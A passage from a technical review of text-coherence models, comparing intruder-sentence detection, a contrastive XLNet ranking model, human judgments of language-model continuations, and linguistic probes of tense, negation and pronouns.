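| Only ALBERT right | 181 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 223 | 2 |

The model's advantage comes almost entirely from the 181 damaged documents that it detected and the readers missed. Shen and colleagues found that 97% of these needed fact-checking, which the instructions had told readers not to do. That leaves about five documents where ALBERT detected a break visible in the text and the readers did not. The readers detected such a break in seven documents where ALBERT did not, so the two performed about equally on incoherence that a reader could see.

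The readers did better than ALBERT on the original documents. ALBERT wrongly flagged an intruder sentence in 75 of them, compared with 11 for the readers. In 73 of the 75 documents ALBERT got wrong, all five readers correctly found no intruder.

The labels record how the researchers made each document, but a coherence score is supposed to predict how a document reads. ALBERT's flag on the Newport Tower passage matches the label but not the readers' judgment. The published breakdown allows a rough estimate of how often this happens. ALBERT found 170 of the 177 intruders that the readers found, but it also flagged about 300 documents that all five readers considered coherent, so the readers agreed with only a little over a third of its flags. Someone using it to decide which texts need editing would spend most of their time on texts that already read well.

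This argument is limited because it rests on the documents with unanimous answers, and the workers disagreed on most of the test set. Missing facts also can't explain all of the workers' poor score. If they had judged every original correctly and caught every intruder except the purely factual ones, they would have scored about 88%. They scored more than 20 points lower, so they must also have overlooked many breaks that were visible in the text, perhaps because they were reading quickly. A model that never gets tired could well have an advantage on those documents. But beating paid crowd workers through steadier attention would not show that the model judges coherence better than a careful reader does.

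### Coherence, stored facts and domain style

At least three things could raise a model's score on this test: a grasp of how sentences connect, facts stored during pretraining, and familiarity with how Wikipedia or CNN articles usually go.

The evidence for the first is fairly strong. ALBERT shared nearly all of the readers' correct detections. Shen and colleagues also report accuracies of at least 87% for ALBERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large and XLNet-Large on documents with breaks in flow or logic that people detect easily. (They tested particular faults, such as a wrong tense or an implausible number, with a separate set of hand-edited intruders.)

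Stored facts are the natural explanation for the 181 documents. ALBERT's pretraining data included Wikipedia, so it may have included the undamaged version of a test document. A model that has stored the original paragraph can identify the replaced sentence without judging coherence. As a precaution, Shen and colleagues drew the test documents from 37 old copies of Wikipedia and kept only articles that differed substantially from their current online version. This makes it harder for a worker to look up the answer, but it protects less against a model pretrained on an older copy.

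Shen and colleagues suspect that memory plays a part, suggesting that ALBERT often fails where the test document differs from the version it saw in pretraining. But they saw no obvious difference between the factual intruders it caught and those it missed. Elsewhere they give a different explanation, attributing the model's advantage on documents that people find difficult to accidental regularities in the data. Articles about events after the end of a model's pretraining data would help to decide between these explanations, because the model could not have memorised them.

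The evidence for domain style comes from tests where the training and test sources differ. ALBERT's accuracy on Wikipedia falls from 81.7% to 66.6% when it is trained on CNN instead of Wikipedia, and its F1 falls by more than half. Both versions start from the same pretrained model, so a lack of stored facts can't explain the drop. The CNN version might have learned cues that work only in news, or the Wikipedia version might have learned to use its stored facts because many Wikipedia intruders can't be found any other way.

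When ALBERT trains on Wikipedia, it loses only about eight points on CNN, less than it loses in the other direction. Differences in style alone should produce similar losses both ways. A simpler explanation is that the CNN intruders are easier to spot. Shen and colleagues point out that news stories contain many names, which make a foreign sentence conspicuous, and that they had fewer CNN documents to search for a close match. A model can learn to spot easy intruders without picking up subtle cues, but training on hard intruders usually prepares it for easy ones too.

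The CNN-trained version may even be closer to human readers. On the 1,977 unanimous documents it reached 78.8% accuracy and an F1 of 42.9%, against 79.5% and 45.4% for the readers. Similar scores can come from different mistakes, and the paper does not break down this version's errors, so this is only a possibility. If so, the model with the lower score would better match what readers notice. Anyone who trains models on intruders in order to judge generated text, and picks the one with the highest detection score, could then be picking the one that relies most on facts.

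Pretraining alone provides little of this ability. ALBERT's pretraining includes predicting whether two consecutive stretches of text are in the right order, and Shen and colleagues credit this task for ALBERT's lead over the other models. But when they kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, its accuracy on Wikipedia dropped to 57.3%, the same as always answering "no intruder". The model's ability to detect intruders therefore depends heavily on the examples used to train it.

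### Intruders in recent work

Topic is another possible shortcut, and Nguyen, Le and McAuley (2025), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Text Incoherence Detection*, give an idea of how much it can help a model find intruders. They adapted the INSteD procedure to computer science abstracts and introductions, Wikinews and Simple English Wikipedia. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random intruder gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary sentence, so guessing gives 50%.

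One baseline uses an off-the-shelf model to turn sentences into vectors, adds up each sentence's similarity to its neighbours, and treats the least similar sentence as the most likely intruder. Its AUC ranged from 71% on the introductions to 89% on Simple English Wikipedia. The paper's own model, IText, learns to treat neighbouring sentences as belonging together. It trains without labels on the same documents, intruders included, and its AUC ranged from 88% to 92%. On Simple English Wikipedia, it beat the baseline by only about three points.

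The test favours the baseline and any other method based on the same vectors, because Nguyen and colleagues used those vectors to choose the intruders, accepting only sentences that were not very similar to the ones they replaced. When they drew intruders for the abstracts from the 10 most similar documents instead of the 100 most similar, the AUC of both methods fell by about four points, as expected if differences in topic helped reveal the intruders. INSteD also draws its intruders from only ten documents, so topic may be less useful for finding them. Two older models that encode the sentence and the document separately did no better on INSteD than always answering "no intruder".

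Even a very crude measure works when the intruders come from unrelated documents. Liu and colleagues replaced sentences with such intruders and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a language model (here the small and old GPT-2) gives a text a lower probability. Foreign sentences raised perplexity by 35.9 standard deviations of the normal variation between samples of human writing, a harmless paraphrase by 1.4 and an inserted contradiction by 1.1. So a measure can detect foreign sentences very well and still score a contradiction about the same as a paraphrase.

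The closest equivalent for large language models that answer a prompt is the benchmark in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In one of its seven tasks, the model must find the sentence that doesn't fit the theme of a paragraph. One language model writes each problem, a second checks it and a third tries to solve it. If the third succeeds, the first writes a harder version, and this repeats until the third fails or the process reaches a limit.

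On the final problems of this task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 65.75%, GPT-4o scored 62%, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 59%. GPT-4o wrote the easy first versions of the problems, and its average over all seven tasks fell from 94% on those to 72% on the final versions. The low scores on this task therefore don't mean that the models find intruders hard in general. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

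Selecting problems that a model got wrong, like using the XLNet filter in INSteD, risks keeping problems that have no clear answer along with those that are hard. The checking step is meant to remove the unclear problems, and it seems to help. GPT-4o, reviewing problems it had helped to create, approved 87% of those made with the check and 38% of those made without it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash approved 99% of the unchecked problems, so a model's approval is weak evidence that a problem is sound. Readers' answers to the same problems would be better evidence.

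Every paragraph in the task also contains an intruder, so a model can succeed by choosing the sentence that fits least. It never has to recognise that a paragraph has no intruder, which readers did clearly better than ALBERT on INSteD.

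## A contrastive ranking model tested on language-model continuations

Jwalapuram and colleagues had all worked with Mohiuddin on the study in which shuffle-trained models did badly on translations and summaries, and they suspected that the problem was the training rather than the network design. They trained their own model on a harder version of the shuffle test and checked it against people's choices between passages written by language models. It beat the older Unified model by 21 percentage points on summaries but only barely on the language-model passages, where it may not have been far above guessing.

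### The scorer

The model uses XLNet to turn a whole document into a vector of 768 numbers. XLNet learned in pretraining to predict words in many different orders, so it uses the context on both sides of a word. One more layer computes the coherence score as a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, with learned weights. Unlike the earlier models, the model has no entity grid and no dedicated component for neighbouring sentences. Jwalapuram and colleagues expected a large pretrained network to have already learned most of what the task requires, so that training would only have to teach it to apply that knowledge.

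The researchers trained the model on *Wall Street Journal* articles of at least four sentences. Memory limits required cutting documents off at 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they split articles of 20 or more sentences into ten-sentence blocks, each treated as a document. This gave 46,522 training examples, in which each original appears 20 times with different shuffled copies.

The simplest version of the model uses the pairwise ranking loss with a margin of 0.1. With this loss, each example has one shuffled copy, so the model is trained on 20 shuffled copies of each original, although a block of ten sentences has more than 3.6 million possible orders.

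### Five shuffled copies at once

The contrastive version sets each original against five shuffled copies. Its loss is

loss = −ln [ exp(original) / (exp(original) + Σ exp(copy − margin)) ]

where "original" and "copy" stand for the model's scores and the sum runs over the five copies. The fraction is the original's share of the total after the exponential function has turned all the scores into positive numbers. The loss approaches zero as that share approaches one.

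Suppose the model gives the clock story a score of 2.0 and five scrambled copies scores of 1.8, 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. With a margin of 0.1, the original contributes 7.39 to the total and the copies contribute 5.47, 2.46, 1.49, 0.90 and 0.55. The original's share is 7.39/18.27, or 40%, and the loss is 0.91. If the original's score rose to 4.0 and the others stayed the same, the loss would fall to 0.18.

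The model would learn nothing from these scores under pairwise ranking, because the original already beats every copy by more than the margin. Under the contrastive loss it would still learn, most strongly from the copies that score closest to the original. The gradient for each copy's score is proportional to that copy's share of the total, which is 30% for the copy at 1.8 and 3% for the one at −0.5.

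Oddly, the margin in this formula lowers the copies' scores, which makes the loss slightly smaller and the task slightly easier. In pairwise ranking, a margin requires an extra gap between scores. A margin of 0.1 shrinks each copy's contribution by about 10%, so it probably made little difference to the results.

### Mining harder copies

Most random shuffles are easy to spot. Once a model has learned to give low scores to texts that open with "He", it will gain little from more examples like the scrambled clock story. The order 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 is harder to spot because it opens properly. The only sign of shuffling is the sentence "It had stopped working years before he died", where "he" now seems to refer to the repairer.

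To find such copies, Jwalapuram and colleagues train the model in rounds of 200 examples. The first round uses random shuffles. Before each later round, the current model scores 50 shuffled copies of every original, and the five highest-scoring copies become that round's negatives. Since each original appears 20 times, the search covers 1,000 copies of it, compared with 100 in the plain contrastive version.

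Some shuffled texts still read well, like the weather report with one sentence per region. A good coherence model should give these high scores, but the mining step would then pick them out and train the model to score them lower. The paper doesn't measure how much harm this does, but Jwalapuram and colleagues report that training became unstable when they added hard negatives to the plain contrastive model, with accuracy on held-out articles fluctuating. They attribute this to the large corrections that the hardest examples cause, though mislabelled examples might also contribute.

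### The momentum encoder and its queue

To remedy this, they added a second XLNet, called the momentum encoder. It also helps with limited memory, because a graphics card can process only a few long documents at once, which limits how many copies the model can compare directly. The momentum encoder turns the mined copies into vectors, and a queue stores the latest 1,000. An extra loss, which makes up 15% of the total, falls as the main encoder's vector for an original gets closer to the momentum encoder's vector for the same original, relative to the vectors in the queue.

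Stored vectors are useful only if they remain comparable with new ones, so the momentum encoder, which produces them, has to change slowly. After each training step, each of its weights becomes 0.9999999 times the old value plus 0.0000001 times the matching weight in the main encoder.

The momentum encoder also reads only a random run of at least four sentences from the original, which is meant to make the model less sensitive to length.

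With these settings, the momentum encoder is nearly frozen. AI Singapore's *Coherence-Momentum*, a public version of the model, was trained for about 46,000 steps, after which the starting weights would still make up 99.5% of the momentum encoder. Ten times as many steps would leave 95%. At this speed, the momentum encoder works more like a fixed reference that keeps the main encoder near its starting point than like the average of many past versions that Jwalapuram and colleagues describe. That could also explain why training became stable.

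The queue's contribution is less clear. The printed formula compares the queued vectors with the momentum encoder's vector for the original, not with the main encoder's. Training doesn't adjust the momentum encoder directly, so under this formula the queue couldn't push the main encoder's vectors away from those of shuffled text. It could only change how strongly training pulls the two vectors for the original together, and with 1,000 entries that effect would be very small. The paper reports that results vary with queue length, so either the code differs from the formula or some of that variation is noise.

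### Where the gains came from

Jwalapuram and colleagues retrained the Unified model on their own data for comparison. The LMvLM column gives Krippendorff's alpha, and the others give pairwise accuracy in percent. For INSteD, the model had to score the original document above the version with an intruder sentence.

| Model | Shuffled news | SummEval | LMvLM | INSteD, CNN | INSteD, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
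| Unified | 94.11 | 46.28 | 0.463 | 67.21 | 55.97 |
| XLNet, pairwise | 98.23 | 64.83 | 0.458 | 91.96 | 70.85 |
| XLNet, contrastive | 98.59 | 66.93 | 0.468 | 92.84 | 71.86 |
| Full model | 98.58 | 67.19 | 0.473 | 93.36 | 72.04 |

Most of the improvement on summaries and intruder tests comes from fine-tuning XLNet. On SummEval, replacing the Unified model with XLNet while keeping the pairwise loss adds 18.6 points. The contrastive loss adds another 2.1, and the hard negatives and momentum encoder together add 0.3. The pattern is the same on the intruder tests and on a test in which the model chooses between two endings to a short story.

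The figures are averages over five training runs, and the SummEval results varied by about one point between runs. The 2.1-point gain from contrastive training is therefore probably real, but the 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. However, the contrastive model was trained on five times as many shuffled copies as the pairwise one. A pairwise model trained on 100 copies of each original might have gained as much, so the improvement can't be attributed to the form of the loss without that comparison.

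Steen and Markert cite this work as evidence that including damaged copies of other documents in training helps. In the full model those copies are in the queue, which was added at the same time as the hard negatives, so the copies can account for at most 0.3 points on SummEval.

An accuracy of 67% is well above guessing, but the model still gets one pair in three wrong. Some of these errors almost certainly come from pairs whose summaries the experts rated equally, since the 12,000 pairs are all the possible ones.

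On LMvLM, by contrast, switching to XLNet did not help, and the full model beat the Unified model by only 0.010. Jwalapuram and colleagues still mention LMvLM among the tests that support their claim that the full model generalises better. How strongly it supports that claim depends on how they collected the human choices and what the alpha measures.

### How people judged the continuations

LMvLM stands for one language model versus another. Jwalapuram and colleagues took prompts from WritingPrompts, a dataset for story generation, and had four models continue them: GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL, CTRL and GPT-3. They cut each continuation at about 150 tokens, a little over 100 words, and paired continuations of the same prompt. Texts this short are unlikely to show faults that develop over a whole story.

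Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair. They came from the native English-speaking regions of Canada, Britain and the United States, and each had completed more than 10,000 tasks with an approval rate above 98%. The instructions explained coherence with examples, including a passage that keeps jumping between John, Jenny and a piano shop. But workers were also told to consider "the general quality of the text", so they could follow the instructions and still prefer a passage because it was livelier or had fewer grammatical errors.

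The instructions asked workers to choose "neither" only rarely. The researchers removed ties and pairs with low agreement, then calculated the alpha of 0.84 from the remaining 1,046 pairs. If the choices were spread evenly between the two positions on the screen, this alpha means that any two workers disagreed about 8% of the time and that all three chose the same text in roughly 88% of the pairs, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random.

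Removing pairs with low agreement raises agreement, so 0.84 doesn't measure how well people agree on the coherence of such texts in general. It also makes the test easier, because the remaining pairs have a clear winner. Many of them may compare GPT-3 with the far smaller GPT-2 Small, in which case a model that only recognised the style of the best generator could agree with the workers quite often. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs removed or break down the results by generator.

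Close calls are also the pairs on which anyone comparing two good systems most needs help, and the model would probably do worse on them than it did here.

### What an alpha of 0.473 means

Jwalapuram and colleagues report an alpha for each model's agreement with the workers, but they don't explain how they combined the model's choices with the three sets of human choices. They could have done this in at least two ways, which lead to very different conclusions.

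If alpha compares the model directly with a worker, 0.473 means they chose the same text about 74% of the time, which would be a respectable result.

The other way is to treat the model as a fourth worker and calculate one alpha for the whole group. Three of the six pairs of raters then contain only people, who disagree with each other 8% of the time. If the fourth rater tossed a coin, it would disagree with each worker 50% of the time, and the average across all six pairs would be 29%. Chance disagreement is 50%, so alpha would be 1 − 0.29/0.50 = 0.42. If the fourth rater always sided with the majority of the workers, alpha would be about 0.88. The model's alpha of 0.473 therefore means that it chose the same text as a worker about 55% of the time, and the Unified model's 0.463 means 54%.

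The results fit the second reading better. Older models in the paper that otherwise perform close to chance have alphas between 0.40 and 0.42 on LMvLM, which is what random guessing would produce under that reading. If alpha compared each model directly with the workers, those models would have agreed with them on about 70% of the pairs, which is hard to reconcile with their results elsewhere. The Unified model would have agreed on 73%, although it ordered fewer than half of the SummEval pairs correctly.

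This is an inference from the numbers, and raw agreement percentages would confirm or refute it. If it is right, the filtering also raised the alpha for every model, including one that guesses at random, because the group's alpha includes the workers' agreement with each other. If the workers' agreement had been 0.50 instead of 0.84, random guessing would have scored 0.25.

Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that the Unified model beat the pairwise XLNet model on LMvLM because its training included predicting words, which might help with text from language models. But the gap is only 0.005, which under either reading is at most about five of the 1,046 pairs. The pairwise model's own result varied by 0.02 between runs, so the gap may be due to chance.

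### Shuffled sentences or intruders

In another experiment, Jwalapuram and colleagues trained the plain pairwise XLNet model on different data. They took the CNN and Wikipedia documents from INSteD and either shuffled the sentences or kept the intruder sentences that Shen and colleagues had inserted.

| Training texts | Damage | Training pairs | Shuffled news | SummEval | LMvLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
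| *Wall Street Journal* | Shuffled | 46,522 | 98.23 | 64.83 | 0.458 |
| CNN | Shuffled | 52,607 | 97.03 | 66.63 | 0.483 |
| Wikipedia | Shuffled | 66,679 | 96.89 | 64.53 | 0.491 |
| CNN | Intruder | 25,852 | 95.48 | 57.85 | 0.502 |
| Wikipedia | Intruder | 41,135 | 95.24 | 53.03 | 0.490 |

The model trained on CNN intruders has the paper's highest alpha on LMvLM, but it is nine points worse on SummEval than the model trained on CNN shuffles. The best training task therefore seems to depend on the kind of machine text being scored.

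Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that this has to do with how similar the two texts in a pair are. Two summaries of the same article have much the same content, so they may differ in how they arrange it, and training on shuffled sentences should help. Two continuations of the same prompt can go in different directions, so detecting sentences that don't belong may help more.

For summaries, there is strong evidence that training on shuffled documents works better than training on intruders. It scores 8.8 points higher with CNN texts and 11.5 higher with Wikipedia, far more than the variation between runs. The smaller number of intruder pairs can't be the main reason, because the model trained on Wikipedia intruders had nearly as many pairs as the one trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and still scored 12 points lower on SummEval. The models trained on intruders could also recognise bad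 ordering. Both got 95% on the shuffle test without having seen a shuffled document in training, yet one of them was only three points above chance on summaries.

One reason could be that the sentences of a summary all come from, or paraphrase, a single article, so summaries rarely contain the fault the model was trained to detect, a sentence from another document. Many of the intruder sentences in the Wikipedia data also cause only factual errors, which readers of a summary might not notice, and the model trained on that data did worst.

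The other half of the reversal is much weaker. With CNN texts, intruders beat shuffling on LMvLM by 0.019, or at most 20 of the 1,046 pairs. With Wikipedia texts, the two scores are nearly identical (0.490 against 0.491). If sensitivity to foreign sentences improved performance on continuations, it should have done so with both sets of texts.

The source of the training text seems to matter at least as much. Switching from *Wall Street Journal* shuffles to CNN shuffles raised alpha by 0.025, and switching to Wikipedia shuffles raised it by 0.033. All four plain models trained on INSteD documents have a higher alpha on LMvLM than the full model with its hard negatives and second encoder. On SummEval, training the plain model on CNN shuffles brought it within 0.6 points of the full model, perhaps because SummEval's summaries are of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

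An experiment by Steen and Markert supports one part of the explanation, that training on pairs with identical content can leave a model unprepared for pairs with different content. They paired intact news summaries with shuffled versions of different summaries, so the two texts no longer had the same words or length. The Unified model did very poorly, especially when the intact summary was long, and another model trained by pairwise ranking preferred longer texts even when they were shuffled. A RoBERTa model trained to label individual texts as shuffled or intact did well whatever the difference in length.

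Intruder training gives the model little more practice at comparing unrelated texts than shuffling does, because a five-sentence document and its damaged copy still share four sentences. Any advantage on LMvLM would more likely come from the kind of fault the model trains on. A continuation that drifts from its subject looks something like a document with an intruder, and the workers' instructions gave a passage that keeps changing subject as an example of incoherence.

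The LMvLM data could help distinguish between these possibilities. If the difference in content between the two texts matters, intruder training should help most on pairs whose continuations have the least in common. If drift matters, the training should help most on pairs whose rejected continuation changes subject, regardless of how similar the two continuations are.

### Later use of the model

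Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of damage in *CoUDA*, training a model on shuffled documents and on documents with a replaced sentence. They considered INSteD's intruders too easy to detect, so they had a language model write the replacements from only the text before the gap or only the text after it. The new sentence then tends to fit one side and clash with the other.

For comparison, they retrained Jwalapuram and colleagues' full model on CNN and Wikipedia documents, replacing XLNet with the much larger ALBERT-xxLarge. Its Kendall's tau on SummEval, calculated among summaries of the same article, was 0.34. If there were no ties, that would equal an accuracy of 67%, the same as the original model's. Its accuracies on INSteD, 94.2% for CNN and 72.1% for Wikipedia, were also within a point of the original's. Adopting a pretrained network had brought a large gain, but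 using a larger network and new training texts seems to have added very little.

CoUDA's tau on SummEval was 0.46, equivalent to agreeing with human readers on the order of about 73% of pairs, and it scored 98.5% and 79.1% on INSteD with half as many parameters as the ranking model. This suggests that the ranking model was limited by its training method rather than its size. However, CoUDA also learns to label single texts instead of ranking them, and its final score combines a score for the whole text with the average score of neighbouring sentence pairs. The result is therefore encouraging for mixed damage but doesn't prove that the mixture caused the improvement.

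Jwalapuram and colleagues offer the original trained model on their code page for evaluating machine-generated text. AI Singapore lists essay scoring, summarisation and language generation as uses for its release, but warns that a score means something only in comparison with another text's score. A teacher could therefore use the model to guess which of two essays is more coherent, but not to decide whether a single essay is coherent enough. The example that comes with the release is narrower still, comparing a company earnings notice with a reordered copy of the same notice.

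Researchers seem to have made little use of Jwalapuram and colleagues' model on newer text. In 2023, a year after the model was presented at the ACL conference, *CoheSentia* still described the field as having no standard or readily available model for scoring coherence. Liu and colleagues' 2026 discussion of dedicated coherence metrics includes CoUDA but not this model, which is also missing from their list of baselines. Zhu and colleagues tested the model again, but only on SummEval's older summaries and on human-written documents with intruders.

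The generators used for LMvLM date from 2019 and 2020, and current models write far better than GPT-2 Small. As generators improve, fewer pairs should have an obvious winner and the remaining faults should be harder to see, which would make the test more difficult for any coherence model. There seems to be no published comparison of the contrastive model's scores with readers' choices on text from any language model newer than GPT-3.

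## Errors of tense, number, negation and common sense

Researchers use linguistic probes to find out which faults lower a coherence model's scores, since its overall agreement with readers does not show this. In each probe, they change one kind of word by hand, leave the rest of the text alone and check whether the model's score changes. On eight such probes, Jwalapuram and colleagues' contrastive model detected every wrong pronoun and nearly every wrong tense. It missed about a fifth of the changed numbers, conjunctions and negations, though readers might accept some of those sentences too.

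### The eight probes

Shen and colleagues wrote each probe by editing about 100 short Wikipedia texts. They intended every edited sentence to stay grammatical. They changed pronouns and determiners to make a sentence conflict mainly with the surrounding text, and changed tense, numbers, negation and conjunctions to test common sense.

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested whether their model, trained only on shuffled news articles, scored the unedited version of each text higher. In the examples below, the replacement appears in brackets after the original word, and the figures are pairwise accuracies in percent.

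| Probe | Example | Full contrastive model | Unified | Transferable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to thing | She [It] was the mother of twins | 100 | 76 | 87 |
| Thing to person | It [She] has been collected in two tankōbon volumes | 100 | 63 | 46 |
| Gender | She [He] is also well known for her [his] role as Mary | 100 | 55 | 49 |
| Past to future | The Danes finished [will finish] first in the 2014 championship | 96 | 86 | 68 |
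| Determiner | he was again sold, this [these] time to the Milwaukee Bucks | 83.2 | 62.1 | 57.9 |
| Number | a career record of 67 [6.7] wins | 80 | 58 | 56 |
| Conjunction | founded in 1908, and [but] has been a non-profit organization since 1956 | 78 | 55 | 54 |
| Negation | He was [not] named as the Australian squad captain | 78 | 60 | 46 |

With 100 texts, a score of 78% has a 95% margin of error of about eight points, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of 96%. The differences among the contrastive model's four lowest scores could easily be due to chance, but the gap between those four and its score on tense is unlikely to be. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, a range that includes half of the Unified model's scores and six of the Transferable model's eight.

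The Transferable model's results on pronouns also show why a probe should test a substitution in both directions. The model scored 87% when "she" became "it" but only 46% when "it" became "she". A model that simply gave higher scores to texts containing "she" would show the same pattern in a more extreme form.

### The hits and misses

The contrastive model handled tense well, getting 96 of the 100 texts right. One of its four misses was the text about the Danes. On its own, the edited sentence reads like a confident prediction, and only the surrounding text could show that the tournament was already over. The year in the tournament's name doesn't show this either. According to International Hockey Wiki's *2014 World Junior Ice Hockey Championships*, Denmark won its division in December 2013, so an article from that autumn could have used the future tense.

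The phrase "6.7 wins" would be wrong in any context, because wins are whole numbers. Jwalapuram and colleagues cite this example when they suggest that their model performs poorly where a text requires common sense, and their explanation fits this case.

It fits their other examples less well. The wording "founded in 1908, but has been a non-profit organization since 1956" is normal English, perhaps better than the original with "and". In the negated sentence, the player was not named captain, which agrees with the later statement that he was not captain of the Wallabies, the national rugby team. "These time" is a grammatical mistake, although the sentences were meant to stay grammatical, and it hardly affects coherence. The model missed all of these examples, but only the one with 6.7 wins is incoherent on its face. Five chosen examples can't show how common such doubtful cases are among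 all the misses.

The perfect pronoun scores may not show that the model captures connections across a text, though Jwalapuram and colleagues take them as evidence that it does. Their three pronoun examples all contain a clue within the sentence: a mother is not an "it", a woman is not published in volumes, and a man seldom plays Mary. Shen and colleagues give a better example, about a man who was never convicted of one charge and was soon out on parole. Changing "he" to "she" leaves a sensible sentence, so a model needs the surrounding text to identify the person and detect the error. Scoring the edited sentences alone would show how many of the 300 pronoun texts required that context.

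### What the model was comparing

Shen and colleagues took documents that already contained an intruder sentence and changed a word in that sentence to see whether this made the intruder easier to find. Jwalapuram and colleagues, however, describe the same probes as edits to coherent texts that leave everything except the targeted words identical.

The two papers almost certainly used the same documents, since the determiner probe has 95 texts in both and the other seven probes have 100. If the rest of the text was identical, the model can't have compared the edited text with the intact Wikipedia paragraph, because those two would differ by a whole sentence. It most likely compared a document containing an intruder sentence with the same document after a further edit to that sentence. The text labelled coherent in each pair would then already have been incoherent. Jwalapuram and colleagues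 print only shortened examples, so this is an inference.

On this reading, the 96% means that a wrong tense lowers the score of an already damaged text. It doesn't directly show that the model can tell a sound text from one whose only fault is a wrong tense. An edit could even improve a damaged text. If a sentence about a woman has been inserted into an article about a man, changing "she" to "he" makes it fit better. Shen and colleagues selected the documents by hand to avoid such complications, and the perfect score on gender suggests that they succeeded.

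### How readers reacted to the same edits

Shen and colleagues tested crowd workers and models trained to find intruder sentences. They measured F1 for finding the intruder sentence before and after editing it. Each cell gives the F1 before the edit and the change after it, in percentage points.

| Probe | Readers | ALBERT, trained on Wikipedia | ALBERT, trained on CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to thing | 36.6, +45.3 | 71.8, +8.5 | 20.2, +51.8 |
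| Thing to person | 29.8, +53.9 | 81.0, +2.9 | 27.6, +33.4 |
| Gender | 35.8, +53.4 | 74.0, +25.4 | 21.6, +72.8 |
| Past to future | 40.9, +34.4 | 79.8, +4.3 | 38.0, +30.4 |
| Determiner | 38.0, +1.0 | 75.2, +1.3 | 30.9, 0.0 |
| Number | 37.3, +24.2 | 63.9, +10.4 | 23.0, +16.0 |
| Conjunction | 40.5, +8.7 | 83.5, −1.6 | 41.6, +1.3 |
| Negation | 40.4, +36.8 | 79.5, +2.9 | 28.1, +19.2 |

Changed determiners hardly affected readers' judgments, and changed conjunctions affected them only a little. When the contrastive model misses one of these edits, it may well be agreeing with readers. But it gave a lower score to 83% of the texts with a changed determiner, so it was more sensitive to that edit than readers were. That sensitivity would be useful in a grammar checker but may only add noise to a coherence score.

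The model and the readers differ most clearly on negation. Readers did slightly better on negation than on tense changes, yet the contrastive model scored 18 points lower on negation than on tense. One of Shen and colleagues' negated sentences says an actor "did not appear in more than 400 films between 1914 and 1941". The sentence is grammatical, but nobody would write it because it could be true of almost anyone. A reader can notice that without checking any facts.

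The comparison is rough because the readers judged one text at a time and had to mark the faulty sentence, while the contrastive model only had to rank two versions of a text. Readers would probably notice more errors in determiners and conjunctions if they saw both versions side by side.

The changes in F1 also depend on the starting point. ALBERT trained on Wikipedia gained only 4.3 points from the tense change, but it started at 79.8 and finished at 84.1, still ahead of the readers' 75.3. The version trained on CNN is a fairer comparison because it started closer to the readers' level. It gained nearly as much as they did from tense, but only about half as much from negation. None of the three other models that Shen and colleagues trained on CNN gained as much as 13 points from negation, so the difficulty with negation isn't limited to the contrastive model or to training on shuffled text.

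Shen and colleagues report these results only for documents with an intruder, so they don't show how often a model flags an ordinary "not" or a legitimate future tense. A model could do well on the probes by flagging such words everywhere, which would produce many false alarms on real text.

### Choosing the end of a story

StoryCloze tests common sense about whole events instead of single words. Each item is a short story with two alternative endings, both written by people, one of which is implausible. In one story, Karen's new roommate asks her to a concert, she happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. Karen then either becomes good friends with her roommate or hates her. The wrong ending keeps the same people and topic, so matching names or vocabulary does little to identify it.

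Jwalapuram and colleagues' full model chose the right ending in 74.62% of 1,571 stories. The Unified model and three versions of the Transferable model, all trained on the same shuffled news, scored between 49% and 53%. XLNet scored only 52% when the researchers left its pretrained weights fixed and trained only the scoring layer. Fine-tuning the whole network on shuffled news with the ordinary pairwise loss raised that to 71.84%, a surprising gain because the training data contained no stories or implausible events. The contrastive loss and hard negatives added less than three points, about the same as the variation between training runs.

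Much of the older models' poor performance came from their training data. In *How coherent are neural models of coherence?*, Pishdad, Fancellu and colleagues (2020) retrained the Unified model on more than 50,000 short stories. They made incoherent examples by replacing a story's last sentence with another story's. The retrained model chose the right ending 73.87% of the time, almost as often as the much larger XLNet model, on what appear to be the same 1,571 test stories. The figure may be slightly too high because the researchers also used the test stories to decide which stage of training to keep.

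Three other models trained in the same way stayed at 50% to 51%. One of these was CohLSTM, a neural network that tracks how the content changes between neighbouring sentences. It rejected 92.62% of the endings taken from other stories but did no better than guessing on the endings that people had written to be implausible. An ending from another story usually brings in new people or events, which a model can detect without understanding why a character would feel a certain way.

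### Swapped connectives and changes of topic

Pishdad and colleagues also built tests that need no human labels. For connective substitution, they took *Wall Street Journal* articles in which linguists had marked the connectives and the relation each one expresses. They replaced a connective with one of BERT's 20 most probable words or phrases, choosing one that fits its own sentence but expresses a different relation. In one article, "at the same time" becomes "thereafter", so two simultaneous events now happen one after the other.

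The Unified model scored the original higher in 95% to 97% of pairs, compared with only 55% on the conjunction probe. Two differences between the tests could explain much of this gap. Pishdad and colleagues trained the model on swapped connectives, whereas the probe has no training of its own. They also changed half or all of the sentences that contained a connective, while the probe changes only one sentence.

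The high scores may also have little to do with relations between sentences. Pishdad and colleagues found that more than 85% of the replacements for "and" were "but", "or" or "as", so a model could learn which common words tend to be substitutes. SentAvg, a simple model that averages its sentence vectors and ignores their order, scored between 68% and 80% even though it cannot directly check whether a connective suits the two sentences it joins. Pishdad and colleagues did not ask readers to judge the altered articles either, and the example of the school that became a non-profit in 1956 shows that a text can easily remain coherent after a connective is swapped.

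In another test, they replaced a noun or verb in every sentence, or in half of them, with a related word that fits the sentence, such as "sold" for "bought". CohLSTM did best, scoring 96% to 98%, but it had scored only 62% on shuffled versions of the same newspaper articles. A model's score on one kind of damage was therefore a poor guide to its score on another, even with text from the same source.

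Topic switching joins half of one document to half of another. The result resembles a generated text that loses its subject midway, but the order within each half is unchanged. When the two halves had little overlap in topic, the Unified model recognised the original in 92% to 95% of short-story pairs but only 71% of newspaper-article pairs. With halves joined at random, the newspaper figure fell to 62%, although the same model recognised shuffled articles 93% of the time.

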